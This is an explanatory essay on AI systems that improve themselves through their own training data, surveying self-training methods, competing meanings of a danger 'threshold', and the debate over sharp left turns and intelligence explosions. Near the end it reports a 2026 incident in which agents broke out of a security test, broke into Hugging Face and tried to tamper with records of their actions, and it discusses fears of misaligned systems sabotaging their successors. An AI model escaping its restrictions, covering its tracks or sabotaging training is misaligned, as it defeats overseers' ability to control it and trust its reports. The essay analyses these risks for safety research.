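# AI systems that improve themselves by making and selecting their own training data: is there a threshold of danger?

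## How an AI system can improve itself with its own data, and what a threshold would mean

A self-training loop improves an AI model using data the model makes itself. The model generates or rewrites examples, a check selects the better ones, developers train the model (or its successor) on the selection, and the improved model starts the next round. Most research on such loops concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and universities already run limited versions of the loop routinely. Researchers disagree about what will happen as people become less involved, and in particular about whether there is a threshold past which the loop becomes dangerous in a way that ordinary AI development is not.

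A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, they run the model on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the word or fragment that actually came next. In fine-tuning, they continue with a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, because the model produces its own. A person or program scores them, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

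A trained model's behaviour depends heavily on the text and tasks it was trained on. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler (2023), in a research agenda on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, argue that data matter more than the design of the network. An LSTM (an older design) may be worse than a transformer (the current one) at picking up a task from a few examples, but they see no reason to expect that to make it more hostile to its users. Their argument rests on plausibility, and they hold it tentatively, but the effect of data on capability has been measured. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), cites the DataComp project, where better filtering of web text let a 7-billion-parameter model score 64% on a standard multiple-choice exam with 40% less computation than the previous best.

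### One round of the loop

A developer could start with a model that is fairly good at school algebra and have it write 10,000 problems of the form "find a whole number that satisfies this equation". The model attempts each problem 16 times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A short program substitutes each answer into its equation and discards the attempts that fail. The model might solve 4,000 of the problems every time, 3,000 sometimes and 3,000 never. Most of the useful material comes from the problems it solves sometimes, because the model can already solve them but not reliably, and the correct attempts show reasoning that worked. The developer fine-tunes the model on those attempts. Afterwards, the model might solve a problem in 9 attempts out of 16 that it used to solve in 2, and it can sometimes solve a few problems that it never solved before. The model then writes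 a new, harder batch of problems.

Yang and colleagues write the round as three operations. Let π be the model, θₜ its parameters in round t, x a problem, and y an attempt at it.

- Generate: sample attempts y from π(y | x; θₜ).
- Select: keep the pairs (x, y) for which r(x, y) = 1, where r is the check, equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
- Train: choose θₜ₊₁ to maximise the sum of log π(y | x; θ) over the pairs kept, which makes the successful attempts as probable as possible.

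In other versions, the check can return a graded score, which suits reinforcement learning. It can also rank two answers, and training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

The loop can only be as good as r. Algebra is an easy case because checking an answer by substitution is much easier than finding one. Researchers call this advantage a generation-verification gap, meaning that the system is better at telling good outputs from bad ones than at producing good ones. No program can check an essay or a business plan this way, so developers use majority votes among the attempts, another model's ratings, or the model's ratings of its own work.

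The starting model also has to succeed sometimes. *STaR* (2022), the paper that established this kind of loop for written reasoning, reports that the loop failed with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic. It also reports a problem with yes-or-no questions, where a model can reach the right answer by luck, so bad reasoning passes the check and enters the training set. Yang and colleagues describe a "Matthew effect" in which, over successive rounds, successes pile up on easy examples and the difficult ones supply less and less to learn from, unless someone designs the loop to counter it.

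### Better data and better algorithms

Developers can improve a model through data curation, which means choosing, filtering, rewriting or creating its training data, or through algorithmic work on the architecture, optimizer, loss function or training procedure. Pope and his co-authors give examples of both. Their algorithmic examples include RETRO, which lets a model look up passages while it writes; the Hyena operator, a substitute for attention in transformers; and 1-bit Adam, which cuts the traffic between processors during training. Their data examples include Galactica, a model given extended training on a carefully curated collection, and methods in which a language model writes or revises its own fine-tuning examples.

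They considered improvement through data riskier than improvement through algorithms. They pointed out that data directly affects a model's behaviour, and that language models in 2023 were already at or above human level at many simple curation tasks but far below it at AI research. They also thought an algorithmic advance was unlikely to break the methods that developers use to make models behave well. For example, a model with Hyena in place of attention would probably still respond to training on human ratings, perhaps after some annoying tuning.

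The claim about research ability is now out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a recurring test in which a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speedup of real training. But speeding up training code is algorithmic work, and models now do it well.

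The two kinds of improvement are also hard to separate. A new method for making a model invent its own exercises is a training procedure, but its output is data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. A cleaner dataset that saves computation would therefore presumably raise measured algorithmic efficiency, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

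### From AlphaZero to the present

The best-known forerunner is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who had won. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models with *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). Their model wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept those that ended in the known correct answer, fine-tuned on them and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they showed it the right answer and had it produce reasoning that led there. Self-Instruct, from the same year, had a model expand 175 tasks into more than 52,000 instructions with responses. Training on these raised GPT-3's score on a test of instruction-following by 33 percentage points, though the method made only a single pass. Also in 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which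 a model criticises and rewrites its answers using a list of principles and then trains on the results. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language models (2024) graded their own answers and learned to prefer the ones they had graded higher. More recent systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero divide the work between a proposer, which earns reward for problems of suitable difficulty, and a solver. R-Zero begins with no outside problems. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis cautioned in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026) that the real world is far messier than a game.

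### What developers automate now

Yang and colleagues call a process self-improvement only if each round builds on the output of earlier ones and the process runs without continuing human annotation or correction, although other models and automatic checkers may take part. They divide such a system into five stages: data acquisition, data selection, model optimization, inference refinement and autonomous evaluation. Some of these stages are much more automated than others.

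A model can acquire training data by selecting existing text, acting in an environment and recording what happens, or writing new material. Craw4LLM, a web crawler, scores pages by their likely value for pretraining before following their links. It visited 21% of the addresses and kept over 95% of the benefit of an ideal selection. In InSTA, one model invents tasks for live websites, agents attempt them, and an automatic judge keeps the successes, all without human labels. But much synthetic data is written by a stronger model to train a weaker one. Microsoft's phi-1, a small programming model, learned partly from textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. This is evidence that models can learn from model-written text, but weaker evidence that a model can improve by training on text it wrote itself.

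How developers select data depends on the stage of training. Pretraining involves so much text that they mostly use filters that need little compute and score each document once. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they can score examples again as the model changes, or train a selector that learns which examples help. Yang and colleagues found no method with a learned selector in which the main model curated its own training data without a separate module to choose it.

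The model optimization stage changes the model's parameters, either in one pass over a finished dataset or in a repeated cycle, as in the algebra example. Yang and colleagues also include in this stage systems that revise their own update rule or the software around the model. In those systems, the loop changes algorithms as well as data.

Inference refinement does not change the model's parameters. The model drafts, criticises and revises an answer, and the improvement is lost when the conversation ends unless someone trains on the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and can make it worse. Almost every new system in the survey therefore bases the criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking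 up a source.

In the last stage, autonomous evaluation, the system tests itself continuously and uses the results to guide what it learns next. Yang and colleagues think this is necessary because fixed benchmarks go out of date and human testers cannot keep pace. Their vision for the future is a system that combines all five stages and needs people only to start it.

Published work falls short of that vision. Chen and colleagues sort methods by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcome and controlling deployment, or nobody outside the system. Nearly all the papers belong to the second group. Most also improve a model against a fixed external standard, which they call bounded self-refinement, and few let a system change the standard itself. The survey covers only published work, so it may well miss the most advanced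 practice inside companies. Simply training a model on its own text achieves little. When Nakamura and colleagues (2026) continued to pretrain OLMo-2 models on the models' own unfiltered text, neither prediction nor performance on other tasks improved at any size they tried. Yang and colleagues cite this result as a warning.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

The word covers at least four different events in this debate, and any of them could happen without the others.

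Economists usually mean the point at which feedback becomes strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training computation. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for the rate at which it improves, and C for the capability of the models. Past discoveries affect the rate of new ones directly, by making them easier or harder to find. They also affect it through capability, since better algorithms give better models and better models help with research. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and the condition is

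ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

If the left side is 0.8, doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by about 1.74, which is less than double, so percentage growth slows down. At 1.2, the same doubling multiplies the rate by about 2.3, and percentage growth speeds up. At exactly 1, growth stays exponential. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the condition holds if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that pools many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising. The gap between 9% and 15% is too small to support a firm conclusion from such a rough calculation. The elasticities can also fall again when data, computation or some unautomated task becomes the bottleneck, in which case growth speeds up only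 temporarily.

A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted. It differs from acceleration, which can be smooth, with each small step arriving a little sooner than the one before. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy has lately taken around 15 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be a drastic acceleration. A discontinuity doesn't require a feedback loop, because one unexpectedly good training method could cause it.

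In a third sense, the threshold is the point where people can no longer follow or correct what the process is doing. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself*, fear that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. This point need not coincide with strong feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "closure" to mean, roughly, how fully AI-made research contributions are incorporated into the next system. Closure can be high while many people still take part, if they assess and integrate the contributions efficiently, and it can be low in a highly autonomous system whose outputs keep failing their tests. Oversight is also limited by how fast people can work. Anthropic reports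 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Finally, a threshold can be a level of ability, set in a developer's safety policy, at which the company has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. People set these levels and can change them. A model may reach one without any change in the pace of progress, and progress could start to accelerate before any model reaches one.

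Some influential claims combine two of these meanings. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) describe AI systems able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company as a "critical threshold", because they hypothesize that such systems would set off runaway feedback. Their threshold is a level of ability that is dangerous because of the feedback they expect to follow. Cunningham and colleagues accept that fully automating research might accelerate progress in this way but deny that it must, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the systems become better at finding them. They add that an acceleration could be confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind.

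### "Recursive self-improvement"

The most common term for all of this, "recursive self-improvement", has no settled meaning either. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of advanced AI systems, compared its uses in a short research note. Everyone uses it for feedback in which a model's capability helps produce better models, but they disagree about how strong the feedback must be. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any amount of feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. METR's researchers decided to avoid it as a technical term and to discuss the strength of the feedback instead.

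The term "recursive self-improvement" is confusing partly because its meaning has varied over time. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects formulations going back to I. J. Good, the British mathematician who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and so bring about an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later used "recursive self-improvement" for something a "seed AI" would achieve only after it had considerable general intelligence and understood its own workings. By 2026 Clark was distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate. Journalists use the term even more broadly, and Axios has applied it to models that keep learning after release.

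Two people can agree on the facts about a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started there, because they define the term differently. It has been under way for years in the loosest sense, but by Favaro and Clark's definition it had not happened at Anthropic as of June 2026, even though Claude was writing most of the company's code by then.

Researchers hold three different positions on self-training. Some think a self-training loop that works reliably is itself the critical threshold, because capability will then grow faster than people's ability to control it. Others expect bounded and largely predictable gains, as in the rest of machine-learning research. A third group worries less about speed than about what many rounds of training on self-made data do to a system's values and concepts, which could go wrong even if capability grows slowly.

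## The case that a working self-improvement loop is a critical threshold

The argument for treating a reliable self-training loop as a critical threshold is that once a system supplies most of its own new data, methods and corrections, its developers may have little time to notice and fix a problem. Progress can't run far ahead of people while they still supply most of these. The argument is much older than language models, and its most detailed current version concerns a kind of system that may not exist yet.

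### Good, Yudkowsky and Soares

Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity would also outdo them at designing machines. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that the argument implicitly relies on repetition: the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. But repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion, so Good's conclusion also needs a claim about the size of the gains. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving, no machine in the series will be more than about 21% better than the first.

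Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for such a threshold in essays he wrote in 2008. People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, but always with brains they could not redesign. An AI system could improve the algorithms it uses to make improvements. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to fizzle out, because each improvement helped too little with the next, or to accelerate enormously. Steady, moderate growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely. His argument is fairly persuasive for an idealized loop that depends only on its own output. Real AI development also depends on chips, experiments and long training runs, which can slow a loop without stopping it.

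In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "sharp left turn". He guessed that some team's AI would begin to generalize so far beyond its training that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threaten the world more or less single-handedly. At the same time, its good behaviour would prove shallow and fail to generalize. Soares compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them appetites for food and sex instead of a direct wish for descendants, so they invented contraception once they were clever enough.

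Yudkowsky explained the asymmetry by arguing that experience tends to correct false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that differs from the one the designer intended. Quintin Pope rejects the analogy because he thinks the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

### Learning by running longer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, proposes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that autonomous learning could produce such a leap. AlphaZero had this ability in a narrow form, because the longer it played against itself, the better it became. People have it too. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information.

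AlphaZero could learn this way because the rules of chess provide a perfect check. In mathematics, developers can use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. But human mathematicians built their subject without proof assistants. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. He thinks discernment matters because there is no equivalent of Lean for economics, military strategy, law or deciding how to deploy a powerful AI system safely.

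Byrnes agrees with Pope that autonomous learning requires a generation-verification gap, but thinks this leaves out the most important feature of human discernment, which is that it improves with use, even where no outside authority supplies the right answers. A mathematician with twenty years' experience can sense that something is wrong with a claim she would have accepted as a student. If the judge in a self-improvement loop never improves, the model gains little from further rounds once it reliably produces what the judge rates highly. The model can improve further if the judge improves along with it.

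### Three ingredients and two kinds of judgment

According to Byrnes, open-ended progress requires generating new variations or ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating those so that later work can build on them. Evolution does this through mutation, survival and inheritance. In science, researchers propose ideas, discard most of them and teach the rest to the next generation. An AI that only generates ideas can still be very useful if a person does the selecting, but without that person it will produce more and more nonsense. Byrnes argues that an AI system with all three abilities could go as far beyond present human knowledge as present knowledge goes beyond that of ancient Egypt, and then keep going.

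Byrnes granted that the language models of January 2025 had some discernment. They could often notice in the middle of a problem that their explanation didn't fit the facts, but they couldn't make the correction last. A person who discovers that a belief is false can drop it permanently, and later textbooks leave it out. Only further training could preserve a chatbot's corrections, and Byrnes thought that developers' training methods still depended on existing human knowledge. However, STaR and its successors do select outputs and store the results in the model's parameters, so they have a limited version of all three ingredients. Byrnes's claim has to be that their selection works only where someone already has the answer or a program can check it.

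Selection can rely on new evidence from outside, such as a failed experiment or a bankruptcy, or on discernment, which includes checking an idea for elegance, consistency, and agreement with what one already knows. Evolution uses only outside evidence, mathematicians without proof assistants use only discernment, and most research uses both.

Pope expected AI systems to have difficulty moving into a new field without collecting new data there, so the pace of experiments would limit them. Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense". He compares outside evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because discernment tells a researcher which experiment to run and what the result means. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own field, neuroscience, published papers often already contain the data that would answer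 a question, but nobody has analysed them well. These examples show that good judgment lets researchers learn more from the same evidence, but they don't show how much more, and choosing a five-year clinical trial well doesn't shorten it.

Byrnes also considers the objection that people seem to make little progress in moral philosophy and other fields with little outside evidence, which suggests that discernment alone doesn't achieve much. He thinks this is partly true but goes too far, and he adds that a system could in principle get all its selection from outside evidence. The objection seems more serious than he allows. Mathematics is his best example of progress by discernment, but mathematicians can break a proof into small steps and check each other's work. Few arguments about ethics or military strategy can be checked like that, so an AI that was extraordinarily good at learning mathematics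 on its own could still be mediocre at learning politics that way.

### Why the change might be abrupt and general

Byrnes expects the change to be general because discernment isn't specific to one subject. The same person can recognize an incoherent proof, business plan or historical claim. A training method that gave an AI system this ability should therefore improve it in many fields at once.

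His original case for abruptness, from 2023, relied on AlphaZero, one of the first working systems of its type, which went from random to superhuman play in days. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a chess program gets instant, perfect feedback on every game and can play millions in a few hours, while a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. AlphaZero also wasn't Google DeepMind's first attempt at learning by self-play. The company had already used self-play, along with human games, to train AlphaGo.

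Byrnes's second example is human history. People 100,000 years ago made stone tools. Their descendants built nuclear weapons with much the same brains, and no outside engineer gave them better training data. This is good evidence that a fixed learning system can go extremely far by building on its own discoveries. The process took humans tens of thousands of years, so the example is poor evidence about speed, though an AI system could presumably think much faster.

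By 2025 Byrnes had softened his claim about abruptness. He still thought someone might start a training run with a better method and watch the results climb without levelling off. But he would bet on something "more gradual than literally a single run", with perhaps a couple of years of transition. He didn't find this very reassuring, because he expected people to waste those years.

He also distinguishes autonomous learning from automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI engineers. Early humans learned more with the brains they had, as an autonomous learner would. Automated AI research would be like them breeding more intelligent descendants instead. The two could happen separately, so evidence that AI companies are automating their research doesn't show that they are approaching Byrnes's threshold.

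Byrnes thinks the danger comes from the knowledge that such a system would create for itself. New ideas bring new options, including some that nobody considered when training the system to behave well. People who work with language models today can follow each step, partly because the models need them to, but he doesn't expect this to last. He also thinks that plans to have AI do most of the research on making AI safe are circular. Before the transition, he thinks, AI tools might make safety researchers perhaps 50% more productive. Making them ten times as productive, or replacing them completely, would require systems that already have all three ingredients, which are the systems the research is supposed to make safe.

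### The exchange with Ryan Greenblatt

The most useful criticism of Byrnes's argument came in 2023, in the comments on an essay by Pope arguing against the sharp left turn. Byrnes suggested that a fast takeoff could begin once someone got autonomous learning to work stably in language models or similarly general systems. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that autonomous learning was nothing special.

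Greenblatt pointed out that developers mostly trained language models on human text because it was plentiful and efficient to train on. If autonomous learning is less efficient, developers have no reason to prefer it until the text runs out. A sudden, large algorithmic advance that made it far more efficient could cause a fast takeoff, but so could an equally large advance in ordinary training. Greenblatt added that early versions of autonomous learning already existed. He thought it wouldn't be hard to set up a language model to improve at some kinds of mathematics by self-play with a theorem prover, although it would learn slowly. He guessed that developing a reasonably efficient form would take a moderately large research project at a company like OpenAI, and that it might need about five times as much computation as ordinary training for the same result, though he was very unsure of that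 figure.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose you have a week to come up with a good new AI experiment. You could spend it reading AI papers and textbooks in random order, looking at each word for exactly one second. Or you could spend it as you liked, following promising leads, rereading confusing passages and stopping to think. He thought it obvious that the second week would be far more productive. The first week resembles how language models learn from text, since they read passages in an order they didn't choose and can't stop to think about the hard ones.

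Greenblatt agreed that he would choose the second week himself, and that the brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible. He imagined AI systems that suddenly learned as efficiently as people while keeping their better memories and much longer "lifetimes" (a person reading one word or word fragment per second would need about 317,000 years to read ten trillion). If such a system appeared overnight, he said, an extremely fast takeoff would certainly follow, but he saw no reason to expect it to appear that suddenly. Current AI systems learn inefficiently in many ways. Their failure to learn autonomously is probably one of these, and he expected it to shrink gradually like the others. Today's systems can't learn like a person with a free week, so telling them to try would not help. To get the best experiment ideas out of them, he would still spend most of the computation on predicting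 text.

Byrnes's thought experiment shows that there is a lot of room for improvement, which Greenblatt accepts, but it doesn't show whether developers will gain that improvement in one step or many. Greenblatt's reply shows that the word "autonomous" isn't enough to establish that the improvement would be sudden, which needs a separate argument. He sees no particular reason to expect a large sudden advance here, but he hasn't shown that one won't happen.

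Byrnes's later account of the three ingredients could supply the missing argument. If each ingredient is of little use without the other two, a system might seem unimpressive until the last one is in place and then improve quickly. But partial versions seem useful too. Language models with weak discernment and a narrow checker already improve at mathematics and programming, which better fits Greenblatt's picture of gradual improvement.

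### Language models and the problem of locked-in mistakes

Byrnes doesn't expect today's kind of language model to cross the threshold by training on its own work. In a 2026 online discussion, someone proposed that a million copies of a future Claude model could each gather a week of experience, which Anthropic would then use to train the next model. Byrnes thought this would eventually make the models worse.

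Without selection, the idea fails, as it did in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment. If a model writes text at random according to its own probabilities and then trains on a very large amount of that text, it shouldn't change, because it already predicts its own output as well as possible. Another participant pointed this out, and Byrnes agreed. But developers often make a model favour its likelier words when it writes, and repeated training on that text then makes it more confident without making it better informed. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% probability and a rival answer 40%, its sampling method squares these odds, and it then learns to match its samples exactly. The first answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, then to 84%, 96% and 99.8%, whether or not it is true.

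A better design would have the model think at length, produce a piece of work, and train only on the finished work. Byrnes thought this might work a little. But the model would sometimes train on its own mistakes and become confident in them, which would lead it to make more.

Whether errors build up like this depends on how many new errors each one causes. If a model has 100 false beliefs, and each leads on average to 0.9 new ones in the next round, then each round adds fewer errors and the total never exceeds 1,000. If each false belief instead leads to 1.1 new ones, the tenth round adds about 260 errors and the fiftieth more than 11,000. These numbers are invented, but a small improvement in a model's ability to catch its own errors could similarly separate a loop that degenerates from one that can continue indefinitely. So there could be a real threshold even if every part of the system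 improves smoothly. Crossing it wouldn't necessarily involve a jump in capability, because a loop just past the threshold might improve very slowly. Another participant objected that a model running real experiments and consulting people would have a source of correction that a model reading its own text lacks.

In an interview the same year, Byrnes said he no longer describes language models as heading for a plateau. He expects them to keep improving in many ways but never to match the brain at some things, especially work unlike anything in their training data. He conceded that he would probably not have predicted how capable they have become. He thinks the dangerous autonomous learner will come from a different approach that learns in a more brain-like way. If he is right, the loops that AI companies run today are not the ones to fear most. His claim is also hard to test in advance. He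 says that observing systems from before the transition can't settle what will happen after it, so years of smooth progress with language models would be only weak evidence against it.

### A proposed "introspection threshold"

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also propose a threshold between loops that degenerate and loops that can continue, but they explain it by self-knowledge. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who began to ask in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that below some minimum number of parts, machines could build only machines simpler than themselves, and that above it they could build machines at least as complex. His self-reproducing machine consisted of a working mechanism and a description of that mechanism. Zhang and colleagues suggest that before a language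 model could improve itself indefinitely, it would similarly need an adequate description of itself, along with the ability, which they call introspection, to simulate and evaluate its own operation.

Zhang and colleagues base their mathematics on Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, the theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from e. A program can therefore use its own source code, and they construct one that simulates itself inside a virtual machine.

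The theorem shows that such programs can exist, but not that a system needs to contain one to keep improving. Zhang and colleagues call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for complete autonomous self-improvement. They acknowledge that nobody has a single measure of a language model's complexity, and they treat the claim that current models fall short as a judgment about architecture that the theorem alone does not prove. Their condition is also partly true by definition, since a system can hardly redesign all of itself deliberately without some description of itself. Evolution and AlphaZero both produced enormous improvements without introspection, although a process outside the organism or the network did the selecting. Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence self-improvement methods that level off after a few rounds unless something external checks the results. A poor verifier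 would explain this just as well, so for now the introspection threshold is an interesting analogy with little evidence behind it.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) makes a more conventional case, closer to Good's. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Eth and Davidson. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software, including better training data, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

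As AI systems become better at research, they add to the workforce that makes AI systems, and the better systems that result add still more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher's day of work. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure per researcher is wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones. It also measures labour rather than results, and Chan and colleagues accept that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work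 and that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

According to Anthropic's figures, cited in the same paper, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This seems to count against Byrnes's view that AI can't replace researchers on a large scale before the transition to autonomous learning. It doesn't refute his view, because the easiest quarter of the work might contribute much less than a quarter of the progress.

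Chan and colleagues estimate the speed of an explosion using the returns parameter r, which is above 1 when each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Earlier estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With those estimates, full automation would make each doubling of software quality take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

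Chan and colleagues say that this calculation is conditional. It assumes that AI has already taken over all the research, that r stays high and that nothing else gets in the way. The 90% credible intervals for two of the three estimates extend below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the apparent returns to research may have been returns to computation. They also leave out other factors, such as improvements made after pretraining, that could make r higher. Even if r is higher, it must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical and computational limits.

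They are similarly cautious about other obstacles. Nobody knows whether research experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. There is also little evidence about which research tasks will be hard to automate. Training runs can take three months or more, and possible workarounds, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, may bring only limited gains.

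Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied instead on self-training with automatic checks. This weakens Greenblatt's 2023 point that developers could simply keep using human text, but supports his expectation that they would work out self-training methods when they needed them. For Chan and colleagues, the key question about data is how far these methods extend beyond easily checked subjects. They note that AI research suits these methods because a system can change code, run it and measure the result quickly, while biology may require slower and more expensive experiments.

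They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that is consistent with the evidence, but they don't estimate its probability. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they say that productivity gains from automated research are still below the level an explosion would need but are probably approaching it. They also describe ways the consequences could be milder, for example if AI systems become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general.

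On control, Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less of the AI research, they will lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems in it, and that a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors. They point to a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a security test coordinated, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident is evidence that current systems can escape their restrictions, but it doesn't bear on whether AI progress will accelerate.

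An explosion of this kind would only require AI systems to become very good at AI research, where they can test many of their ideas quickly. They would not need good judgment in every field, which Byrnes's threshold requires. But such an explosion could lead to an AI that crosses his threshold. Even if Byrnes is right that language models can't become open-ended learners themselves, they might do much of the research needed to invent a system that can.

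## The case that it will resemble ordinary machine-learning research

Much of the case for a sudden leap in AI relies on human history, in which people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, argues that this history does not apply to AI. He thinks humans advanced suddenly because, until then, nearly everything that animals learned had been lost. AI development has no loss on that scale, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump. He expects separate advances that people can test and adapt to, although he accepts that progress could become very fast.

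### Why humans advanced suddenly

A brain learns during one lifetime, while evolution slowly changes the genes that build the next generation's brains. In most species, according to Pope, a generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when it dies, and its descendants inherit only a slightly different balance of genes. Humans also use culture to pass on part of what they learn, so each generation starts with better teaching than the last, or, in machine-learning terms, better training data.

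Pope estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, each brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genes.

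The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one step of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but nobody has a common unit for comparing them. Even so, with his other figures unchanged, culture would lose its advantage only if people passed on less than about one part in a billion of what they learned.

On this account, human brains improved smoothly, and the jump didn't require a sudden increase in intelligence. Brains already learned far faster than evolution, but what they learned didn't last. When culture began to preserve some of it, humans could suddenly make use of this faster learning.

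To recreate this situation, a developer would have to train huge numbers of tiny models from scratch, delete each one, and use only their final scores to adjust the design slightly. Real developers instead spend most of their computation on one large model. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final training run. He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in an inner learning process than in the outer one that adjusted it. Researchers later removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

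Developers discard old models when they train new ones from scratch, but Pope thinks this matters little because training computation grows so quickly from one leading model to the next. If each model used ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would be a modest improvement.

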